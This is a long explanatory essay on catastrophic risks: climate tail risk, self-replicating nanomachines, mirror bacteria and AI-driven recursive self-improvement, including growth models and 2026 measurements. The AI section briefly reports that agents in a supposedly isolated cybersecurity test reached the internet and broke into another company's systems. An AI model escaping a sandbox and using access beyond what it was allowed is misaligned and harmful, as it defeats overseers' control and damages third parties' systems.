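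Sea level changes much more slowly. On a path close to Medium, the IPCC expects the sea to be 44–76 centimetres higher in 2100 than it was around 2005. If net emissions of carbon dioxide then stopped, the temperature would roughly level off, but the sea would keep rising for centuries as heat spread into the deep ocean and the ice sheets kept melting. The IPCC expects a rise over 2,000 years of 2–3 metres if warming peaks at 1.5 °C, 4–10 metres at 3 °C and 19–22 metres at 5 °C.

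A sea-level rise of 7 metres over 2,000 years averages 35 centimetres a century. Most countries could adapt to that rate, though they would eventually lose many coastal cities. The long time frame is a weaker reason to delay action here than it was for harmful mutations, because future doctors may be able to undo a buildup of mutations in a few generations, while ice sheets take many thousands of years to regrow. People are also causing the ice loss now.

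### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in 2009 that the small chance of a climate disaster could matter more than everything economists thought likely to happen. His argument starts from the idea that an extra dollar is worth more to people who are poorer. If C is future consumption as a fraction of today's, f(C) is its probability density, and η measures how quickly a dollar gains value as people get poorer, then

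expected value of an extra future dollar = ∫ C^(−η) f(C) dC

Suppose η is 2, so that a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people with a tenth of today's consumption. If that outcome has a probability of 1 in 100, it contributes 1 to the total, about as much as an ordinary future does. If consumption could also fall to a hundredth of today's level with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and to a thousandth with a probability of 1 in 10,000, those outcomes would contribute 10 and 100. Each outcome is a tenth as likely as the one before, but a dollar is worth 100 times as much in it, so its contribution is ten times as large. If this pattern continues, the total grows without limit.

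A distribution has a *fat tail* when the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. If the logarithm of consumption followed a bell curve of known width, the probabilities would fall fast enough to keep the expected value of extra future consumption finite. But nobody has seen such extreme warming before, so people have to estimate the width from little evidence. Weitzman showed that this uncertainty makes the tail fat enough for the expected value to be infinite, which would mean giving up almost everything now to protect future consumption. He called this the dismal theorem. To get a usable answer, he had to set a minimum for consumption, and the answer depended heavily on that minimum.

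Nordhaus, the critic of World3, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under those assumptions, people should pay almost anything to reduce a minuscule chance of a disaster that could wipe them out, such as an asteroid impact, but nobody behaves that way. He also argued that people can learn and change course. In his own model, a catastrophe required high climate sensitivity, severe damage and a failure to respond, all at the same time.

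Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, finds another fault in the mathematics. Weitzman's formula gives a society with no consumption a welfare of minus infinity, but people with no consumption are dead, so their welfare should be zero. If the worst loss is finite, the expected loss is finite too. The expected loss could still be very large, and Baum agrees with Weitzman that uncertainty is a reason to take the risk more seriously.

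The evidence on temperature has since moved towards Nordhaus. Weitzman relied on studies that, on average, gave a 5% chance of a climate sensitivity above 7 °C. Of the two 2026 studies, one gives a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 4 °C and the other a 5% chance of one above 5 °C. But Weitzman had a good answer to the idea that people could change course. He pointed out that carbon dioxide stays in the air long after people discover they have emitted too much. In the new scenario that relies most on reversing past emissions, people have to remove 2.36 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2150, about 60 years of emissions at today's rate.

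Economic damage is much harder to estimate than temperature. In 2017 Nordhaus put the loss from 3 °C of warming at about 2% of world income. In 2024 Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that each additional 1 °C would reduce output by 12%. Even a fairly firm upper limit on temperature may therefore not put a firm limit on the damage.

### From warming to collapse

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) ask whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, and call the subject dangerously underexplored. They define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption of systems such as the food supply. They are more concerned about hunger, extreme weather, war and disease making one another worse than about heat killing people directly. They also note that climate change played a part in the collapse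 or transformation of several past societies.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected that researchers already paid too much attention to implausibly high emissions, but Baum cites work showing that high temperatures get less attention than their probability warrants. Both criticisms can be right, because a researcher can use the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 to estimate wheat losses without asking what a government would do if the wheat harvest, the power supply and a neighboring state all failed in the same year.

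The historical evidence that climate change causes societies to collapse is weaker than it looks. Dagomar Degroot and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers had concentrated on societies that collapsed during past climate changes and overlooked many that adapted. The evidence that climate change causes war is no stronger. Eleven experts questioned by Katharine Mach and colleagues in 2019 estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the previous century. They ranked poverty and weak government as more important, but expected climate's influence to grow with further warming.

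Very large temperature increases would threaten people through a clear mechanism, heat stress. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that at about 7 °C of warming, some regions would at times become too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. At 11–12 °C, those regions would include most places where people now live. Baum notes that some coastal and high-altitude areas would be survivable even after 20 °C of warming, which led the philosopher Toby Ord to doubt that heat stress alone could cause an existential catastrophe. Baum replies that people might still fail to survive in those areas, since they might not grow enough food there.

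Baum accepts that 3 or 4 °C of warming would cause a catastrophe only through a long and uncertain chain of events, but he thinks this uncertainty makes climate change more likely to count as a catastrophic risk. Suppose the best guess is that warming will kill 5% of the population, and a catastrophe is defined as killing at least 25%. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in 30,000. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it is about 1 in 44.

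This shows that a moderate best guess is no reason to ignore the extremes, but the result depends entirely on the width of the curve, which nobody has measured. Baum recommends treating climate change as a significant catastrophic risk until research rules it out. That is a reasonable rule for deciding what to study, but it doesn't provide a probability, and he leaves the size of the risk open.

Wars and government policies did much to cause recent famines, so poor harvests in several large exporting countries at once would be most dangerous if governments responded by banning exports or fighting over supplies. Researchers may find better evidence by studying those responses in past food crises, such as that of 2007–2008, when export bans helped drive up the price of rice.

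## Self-copying machines and mirror bacteria

Greenhouse gases, apart from feedbacks, build up only while people emit them, but something that copied itself would need no further help from people to spread once it was loose. Two arguments about global catastrophe start from the idea of self-copying, one about microscopic machines and the other about bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. In both, the copies spread until they have consumed or displaced much of the other life on Earth. Both claims are conditional, because neither the machines nor the bacteria exist, and they are unlikely to appear unless people deliberately build them.

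### Drexler's replicators

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines smaller than a cell with arms that put molecules together piece by piece. An assembler with the right instructions could build another assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his calculation. Drexler estimated that a complete replicator would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. Placing a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium.

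One replicator working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, the population would double 36 times in those ten hours, to over 68 billion. The replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

The arithmetic is correct. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so reaching the Earth's mass takes 138 doublings, or 38 hours. But the replicators, like the endlessly dividing bacterium, would run out of raw materials long before then, as Drexler himself pointed out.

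Drexler worried most about replicators that could live off the natural world. Tough artificial "bacteria" that ate anything might spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. Artificial plants with leaves as efficient as solar cells might crowd out real plants. He called this the gray goo problem and thought a laboratory accident could cause it.

### Freitas's limits

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first detailed attempt to calculate what would limit such machines. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, starts with the smallest plausible replicator, which has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.)

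The food supply limits the total mass of self-copying machines. Freitas estimated that all living things weigh about 5 trillion tonnes and are 23% carbon, so they could supply at most 1.2 trillion tonnes of carbon-based machines. Ordinary rock has far too little usable energy to feed them. The limit is therefore about a five-billionth of the Earth's mass, but reaching it would mean consuming everything alive. With nothing to slow them, the descendants of one machine would reach it in about two hours.

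Freitas then looked for things that would slow them:

- **Travel.** Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take about a month to cover the globe from one place. From 10,000 evenly spaced places, they would take six hours. Distance would therefore slow an accident much more than an attack.
- **Materials.** Existing designs for such machines used more sulfur than living things contain, so waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. A different design might need less.
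- **Energy.** Diamond-like machines would store more energy than the wood and leaves they were made from. The replicators might have to burn some of the carbon to power the work, and so could not turn all of it into machines. The plants would be just as dead.
- **Waste heat.** Building the machines would release heat, which would warm the planet.

The last of these led to his best-known result, which uses the same energy balance as Murphy's calculation about economic growth. Freitas assumed that making each kilogram of machine would release 100 megajoules. He found that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would take about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to detect.

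The 20-month figure looks too long because Freitas multiplied the 100 megajoules by the weight of all living things instead of the weight of the machines they could become. The resulting heat is five times what he says burning the whole biosphere would release. Using the weight of the machines shortens the time to about five months. People would still have time to notice, but the result also depends on how wasteful the machines are. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, which would let the machines finish in a few hours with the same 4 °C of warming. Freitas replied that nobody had a design nearly that efficient, and that early machines were unlikely to do much better than natural enzymes.

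Very slow replicators would face a different limit, because plants grow back. Freitas estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year to outpace regrowth. Replicators that slow might escape heat sensors, but people would have years to find them by sampling soil and water.

Freitas's least reassuring case is "gray dust", airborne machines that build themselves from the carbon in the air and run on sunlight. Their growth would slow once they began to shade one another, but by then they would also be shading everything else. Ignoring the time they would need to spread, Freitas calculated that they could block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two. Instruments measuring sunlight would therefore detect the dust only about three and a half hours before it blocked all sunlight. He suggested watching for dust much earlier, and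 keeping 88,000 tonnes of defensive machines ready to sweep the air with microscopic nets.

So the limits Freitas found do not stop gray goo by themselves. Most of them give people time to respond, and his optimism depends on a defense that nobody has built. He recommended a moratorium on experiments with free-living artificial replicators, infrared monitoring from satellites, and a long research program on defenses. Freitas and Merkle report that Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned about self-replicating technology, objected to the idea of such a defense. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list message from May 2000, argues that countries might use the new technology to make better conventional and nuclear weapons long before anyone could release replicators, so even a perfect defense against gray goo would not make the technology safe.

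### The 2004 revision

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, published in the journal *Nanotechnology*, that making things molecule by molecule does not require free-living replicators. Drexler (2004) summarizes the argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that systems that do not replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient. A desktop factory could hold vast numbers of tiny fixed arms, each doing one job with chemicals supplied from outside. It could make the parts for a second factory, but it could not move around and feed on plants.

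Freitas asked how fast a replicator could spread, while Phoenix and Drexler questioned why anyone would build one. Their argument makes an accident seem much less likely, because a machine that can find and digest food in the wild needs many abilities that a manufacturer has no reason to give it. It does less to rule out deliberate misuse. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the announcement of the paper, runaway replicators remain possible under the laws of physics, but Drexler called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from more serious concerns, including competition between countries.

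In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) blames the popular fear on a misreading of his 1986 book, which said that sensibly designed replicators would need special materials and be harmless. This is only partly fair to his readers, because the book also warns about omnivorous replicators and laboratory accidents.

Scientists also disagreed about whether assemblers could work at all. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that an arm made of atoms would be too thick and too sticky to put other atoms exactly where they were wanted. Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, already assemble molecules precisely without such arms. Their existence shows that some molecular machines are possible, but not that a general-purpose assembler is, because ribosomes work in water and make a narrow range of products. A committee of the US National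 Research Council reviewed the question in 2006 and, according to Drexler, found that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems could be calculated but not "predicted with confidence".

Four decades after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built the machine it describes. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organization, Drexler said he expected several generations of simpler devices to come first.

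### What makes mirror bacteria different

Bacteria are self-copying machines that already exist, and the fastest double every 15 to 20 minutes. Food shortages, predators, viruses, toxins from rival microbes and immune systems have kept them from consuming the biosphere. The argument about mirror bacteria is that a single change could weaken most of these limits at once.

Many biological molecules are *chiral*, meaning they differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. *Biological risk from the mirror world* gives the example of glucose, which has a mirror-image twin with the same atoms and bonds. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. Enzymes and immune receptors recognize other molecules largely by shape, so a reversed molecule often fits them poorly.

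A mirror bacterium would have the mirror image of every chiral molecule in an ordinary bacterium. Its parts would still fit one another, so it should live much as the original does if it has food it can use. Ordinary bacteria cannot evolve into mirror ones because they would have to reverse all of their chiral molecules at once.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned about such organisms in *Science* that December, alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. Its 38 authors include specialists in immunology, ecology, plant biology and synthetic biology. Some had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most were initially skeptical of the danger. They concluded that they could not rule out mirror bacteria invading many ecosystems and causing widespread deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

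### The four expected limits

Food looks like the strongest limit on mirror bacteria, since most sugars and amino acids in nature have the wrong handedness for them. But common laboratory bacteria can grow using only nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues judge that many natural environments, including the insides of plants and animals, contain enough of these nutrients, though they accept that poorer access to food would put mirror bacteria at a disadvantage.

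Predators might not control mirror bacteria. A virus that infects bacteria needs its host's machinery to read its genes, and a mirror cell's machinery could not read them, so the authors are confident that existing viruses could not infect mirror bacteria. They are less certain about the microscopic animals and other organisms that swallow bacteria, and say only that many might be unable to consume mirror ones.

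Other microbes would still compete with mirror bacteria for some nutrients, but the antibiotics that many of them release as a main way to kill rivals would be much less effective. Most antibiotics work by fitting a particular molecule in the target, and might not fit its mirror image.

These limits interact, because a population grows only if it gains more cells than it loses:

net growth = rate of division − rate of death

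Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary bacteria in some soil divide and die at 30% a day, so their numbers stay level. Poor food limits mirror bacteria to dividing at 10% a day. If freedom from predators cuts their death rate to 5%, their numbers grow by 5% a day, doubling every two weeks and multiplying tens of millions of times in a year. If their death rate falls only to 15%, their numbers shrink by 5% a day until they disappear. Nobody has measured these rates for a mirror bacterium, and fairly small differences between them determine whether mirror bacteria invade.

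The immune system is the most important limit on human deaths. Bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. A healthy body normally clears them, but it first has to recognize them, usually by the shapes of their molecules. Immune cells then cut up bacterial proteins and display the pieces, which helps other cells make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. If the same is true of whole mirror bacteria, they might multiply inside the body with little resistance. Most bacteria need special adaptations to infect a particular host, but a mirror bacterium might not, so it could infect an unusually wide range of species. Plants and invertebrates may have similar weaknesses, though scientists know less about their defenses.

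A shortage of food would also limit the growth of mirror bacteria more than the harm they could do. They could infect people, crops and wildlife again and again while remaining rare in the soil, without replacing ordinary bacteria.

Adamala and colleagues were less hopeful than Freitas about human defenses. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could deploy them throughout the world's forests and oceans, where the bacteria would keep evolving. The researchers also distrusted biological safeguards that would keep mirror bacteria dependent on a laboratory, because the safeguards could fail or someone could remove them.

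### Objections and responses

The evidence becomes weaker at each step. Viruses almost certainly could not infect a mirror bacterium. The claim about immunity is less certain because it extrapolates from results on separate proteins to whole living cells. The body also has defenses that depend little on handedness, such as the bleach-like chemicals that some immune cells release, so immunity would weaken but not vanish. The claim about a global invasion is the least certain, because the bacterium would have to succeed in many different environments. Only a living mirror bacterium could settle these questions, and the authors think nobody should make one. They suggest studying how the immune system reacts to separate mirror molecules, which could strengthen or weaken the case without that danger.

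Existing life might also adapt. Some organisms already have enzymes that break down mirror-image amino acids, and any species that evolved the ability to digest mirror bacteria would have a growing supply of food. But adaptation takes generations, and trees and whales reproduce far more slowly than bacteria.

Past invasions suggest that even a very bad outcome would probably have survivors. People spread a skin fungus among amphibians around the world. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked it to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of which they presumed extinct. Most of the world's roughly 8,000 amphibian species were not on their list. The comparison with mirror bacteria is limited, because amphibian immune systems could at least recognize the fungus.

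Other critics worry about overreacting. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China who works on mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms were still a distant prospect and that broad restrictions could hold back useful research. Mirror molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and colleagues agree that this research should continue. They want to ban work aimed at creating mirror organisms and restrict some of the steps that lead to it. The practical dispute is therefore mostly about how early in the process restrictions should begin.

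Publishing the warning could also have given someone the idea of making a mirror bacterium. *Biological risk from the mirror world* calls the threat distant, and avoidable only if people know about it. That seems right for researchers who might otherwise have made one with good intentions, but awareness does not help with someone who wants to do harm.

The warning has already changed some plans. The US National Science Foundation awarded a grant in 2019 for early work towards a mirror cell, and Kate Adamala, one of the scientists involved, has since given up that goal. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* lists the National University of Singapore among the hosts of meetings on the paper's findings. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. The recommendation does not bind governments, and the paper had called for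 more, including laws and a clear refusal by research funders to pay for such work.

### How the two arguments compare

The mirror-bacteria argument has stronger theoretical support than Drexler's argument about self-copying machines, though not at every step. Ordinary bacteria prove that a cell can feed itself, copy itself and spread, and chemistry gives strong reasons to think a mirror version would work too. Drexler's replicator has no comparable working example. It would have to digest almost any kind of living matter, which no bacterium can do, using machinery whose performance experts could not predict with confidence.

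Both technologies are some way off. Adamala and colleagues think that the ability to create mirror life is probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Nobody has as firm a date for free-living assemblers. But once either was loose, the harm could come within months or years, so anyone applying the time test has to consider both when the damage would occur and when people can still act. Nobody could remove mirror bacteria from the soil, whereas harmful mutations build up slowly enough for later generations to deal with them.

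Checking for limiting factors weakened the gray goo argument in two ways. Freitas showed that heat would probably expose the fastest replicators, and Phoenix and Drexler removed the main reason for building any. Adamala and colleagues argue that the same check does not weaken the case about mirror bacteria, because most of the usual limits depend on molecular handedness. But Freitas quantified his limits, and Adamala and colleagues mostly could not quantify theirs, so they showed only that the limits might fail.

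For now, the most dependable limiting factor is that nobody has much reason to make a mirror bacterium. Chemists can produce useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, so the authors think little would be lost by not making one. This will protect people less well if creating mirror life ever becomes cheap, because a single laboratory could then do it even if all the others refrained.

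## AI that speeds up its own improvement

Drexler's replicators would make more machines like themselves, whereas an AI system that did AI research could make a better successor, which could then do the research faster. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo anyone at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design even better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

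People usually call this process recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that some apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write instead about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

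Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on software because a company can use better software almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

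### The growth model

The standard model uses the same equation as Jones's model of a shrinking population:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, measured by how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. If A doubles, a company can train an equally capable system with half the computing power. dA/dt is the speed at which A improves, R is research effort, and c is a constant. As before, λ measures how much faster A improves with extra effort, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed.

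While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire them. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. With R replaced by A, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1, continues at a constant rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is less than 1. Good was therefore too confident when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

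The table shows what different values of r imply if λ is 1, software efficiency is tripling every year when full automation arrives, and nothing else slows progress.

| r | Pace after one year (start = 1) | Time until the pace is 10 times as fast | Gain in software efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Never | – |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | Never | – |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.9 years | 1,000,000-fold |
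| 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 years | 1,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 years | 130-fold |

If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, all of these times double. The last column matters because software can't improve forever. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years. Given that record, a further 130-fold gain is easy to believe, but a millionfold gain is much harder to assume.

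The ratio r determines whether progress keeps accelerating, not how fast it is at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands it employs now. Full automation could therefore cause a large jump in speed even if r were below 1. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation in which r is 0.7 and the first year after full automation still brings 3.5 years of progress.

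### Estimates of the ratio

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r in three areas of AI research, and their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that at those values, progress would become ten times as fast as it is now within about a year and a half of full automation.

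Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. But one study they cite estimates that software efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, and another estimates tenfold. If effort has tripled each year, r is about 0.8 by the first estimate and 2.1 by the second, so the data can't show whether r is above or below 1.

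AI also does only part of the research now, so R does not yet rise in proportion to A. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by multiplying r by the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% improvement in software. The product is the strength of the feedback loop, and if the product exceeds 1, acceleration sustains itself.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For the loop strength, r, to be 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9% per point, which gives an r of just under 0.6.

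The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, but they also think the loop is getting stronger. The result is also sensitive to r. With r at 1.9 instead of 1, the same calculation gives a loop strength of about 1.1, which is just enough.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

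Suppose that raising either AI labor or experimental computing by 1% raises research effort by 0.5%. If AI labor grows along with A but the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed, effort grows only half as fast as A, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are below 2. Better software would offset some of the chip constraint by reducing the computing each experiment needs.

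Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, a lot depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. If small experiments are enough, computing power limits progress much less. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from small ones.

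Some improvements also need more chips before they do any good. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that past progress in algorithms had mostly helped large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula, where T is the computing power used for training:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. This may exaggerate how much a lack of chips limits progress, because companies that expected to keep buying chips had little reason to look for algorithms that worked well without more.

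Better AI can also earn the money to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this financial loop in its model and finds that it reinforces the technical one. The financial loop is slower because it requires building chip factories and data centers. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

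### Tasks that people still have to do

If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can get. If AI makes 90% of the work instant and the rest takes as long as before, the job gets ten times faster. If AI does that 90% only ten times as fast, the job gets about 5.3 times faster.

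This argument is strong against an unlimited speed-up but weaker against a large one. At ten times today's pace, a decade of progress would take a year. The cap also rises as AI takes over more of the work, reaching a hundredfold at 99%. Davidson and colleagues found that if the automation of both software and hardware research advanced quickly enough, growth could become explosive despite the tasks left to people. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks those will be.

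Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts, because AI will improve some parts of the process much faster than others. For instance, if the programs that control a chip already use 50% of its capacity, AI can at most double their efficiency. Progress then depends on the parts AI has not yet improved.

Training takes time too. The longest runs last three months or more, so a company that trains one model after another on that schedule gets only about four generations a year. Companies can partly avoid this delay by training a finished model further, but nobody knows how much that can improve it.

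### Data

AI companies have relied heavily on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies now have models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works well where a computer can check the answer quickly. AI research has many such tasks, since a program can measure whether a change made training faster. Biology has fewer because someone usually has to run an experiment.

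Progress could therefore accelerate in easily checked subjects but not in others. Cunningham and colleagues call these *narrow* and *broad* capabilities, and they think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near future. An AI that is superhuman at mathematics and programming might then arrive long before one that can run a company or test a drug.

### Hanson's and Thorstad's objections

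Robin Hanson, whose standards for long-range warnings inspired the three tests, has argued against Good's scenario since at least 2008, when he debated it with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expects that machines could make the economy grow much faster, perhaps doubling every few weeks or months, but he doubts that one project could get far ahead of everyone else by improving itself. He argues that most progress comes from many small innovations spread across many organizations. People have also used better tools to make better tools for centuries without any one workshop taking over the world.

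Chan and colleagues reply that AI could contribute much more to its successors than earlier tools did to theirs. Better computers help engineers design chips, but people still do much of the work, whereas AI might eventually do all of it. This answers Hanson's point about tools better than his point about one project pulling ahead. The leaders are now close together, and a May 2026 estimate put freely available models only four months behind the best private ones. If that gap stayed at four months while the pace rose tenfold, it would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Faster progress could therefore give one company a large lead in capability even if its rivals stayed only a few months behind.

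The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that a claim of sustained accelerating growth needs very strong evidence. He argues that the growing difficulty of making further improvements, bottlenecks and scarce resources all count against such a claim. He cites, for example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

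That example supports Thorstad less than it seems to. While research effort rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose about two-millionfold. Transistor counts therefore grew at about five times the rate of effort, which makes r about 5. Ideas became harder to find, but each one improved chips so much that a feedback loop with that ratio would have accelerated. Bloom's figures for the American economy as a whole imply an r of only about a third. The general rule that ideas get harder to find is well supported, but it doesn't determine r for AI software.

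Thorstad also argues that performance tends to rise slowly compared with the resources that produce it. The Epoch index fits this pattern, since each tenfold increase in computing power adds only about 15 points. But the loop's strength depends on how much research speeds up when the software improves, and a small rise in a test score may or may not mean a large speedup. Cunningham and colleagues would have calculated the same strength if they had used a scale on which the same gains looked exponential.

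### "Speed limits" and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society over decades. In a 2025 essay, they argued that AI faces several "speed limits". The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by driving and learning from the results, but their development has taken more than two decades because crashes are dangerous. Learning about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies rightly restrict.

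Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more AI research means faster progress. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because AI cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. The group replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the slow progress of self-driving cars shows that current AI learns inefficiently, not that learning has to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that automation would increase gradually, with no single moment of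 take-off. The group agrees that there would be no sudden jump, but says a continuous increase can still be extremely steep.

On adoption, it argues that the most eager users matter more than the most cautious ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool, but AI companies can use their own models immediately. Later evidence supports this. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026.

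The speed limits apply much better to AI's effects on the rest of the economy. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. So both sides could be right for a while, with very rapid progress inside a few companies and slow change outside them. Narayanan and Kapoor take some comfort from the slow change because they think most risks arise when people deploy AI. But companies deploy models internally first. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

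### Measurements from 2026

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the recent doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. METR then ran short of difficult tasks. In May it said its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, a level that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached.

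Even a perfect measurement of time horizons would leave a large gap in the argument. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to automate all coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Figures from the AI laboratories bear more directly on whether AI is speeding up its own improvement. Anthropic says the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI says the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. These figures show that AI is doing much more of the work, but they don't measure how much faster the work is going. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

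Anthropic's measurements in September showed no sustained doubling of its pace. Two months later, METR reached a different conclusion after 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, which researchers were using mostly as an assistant.

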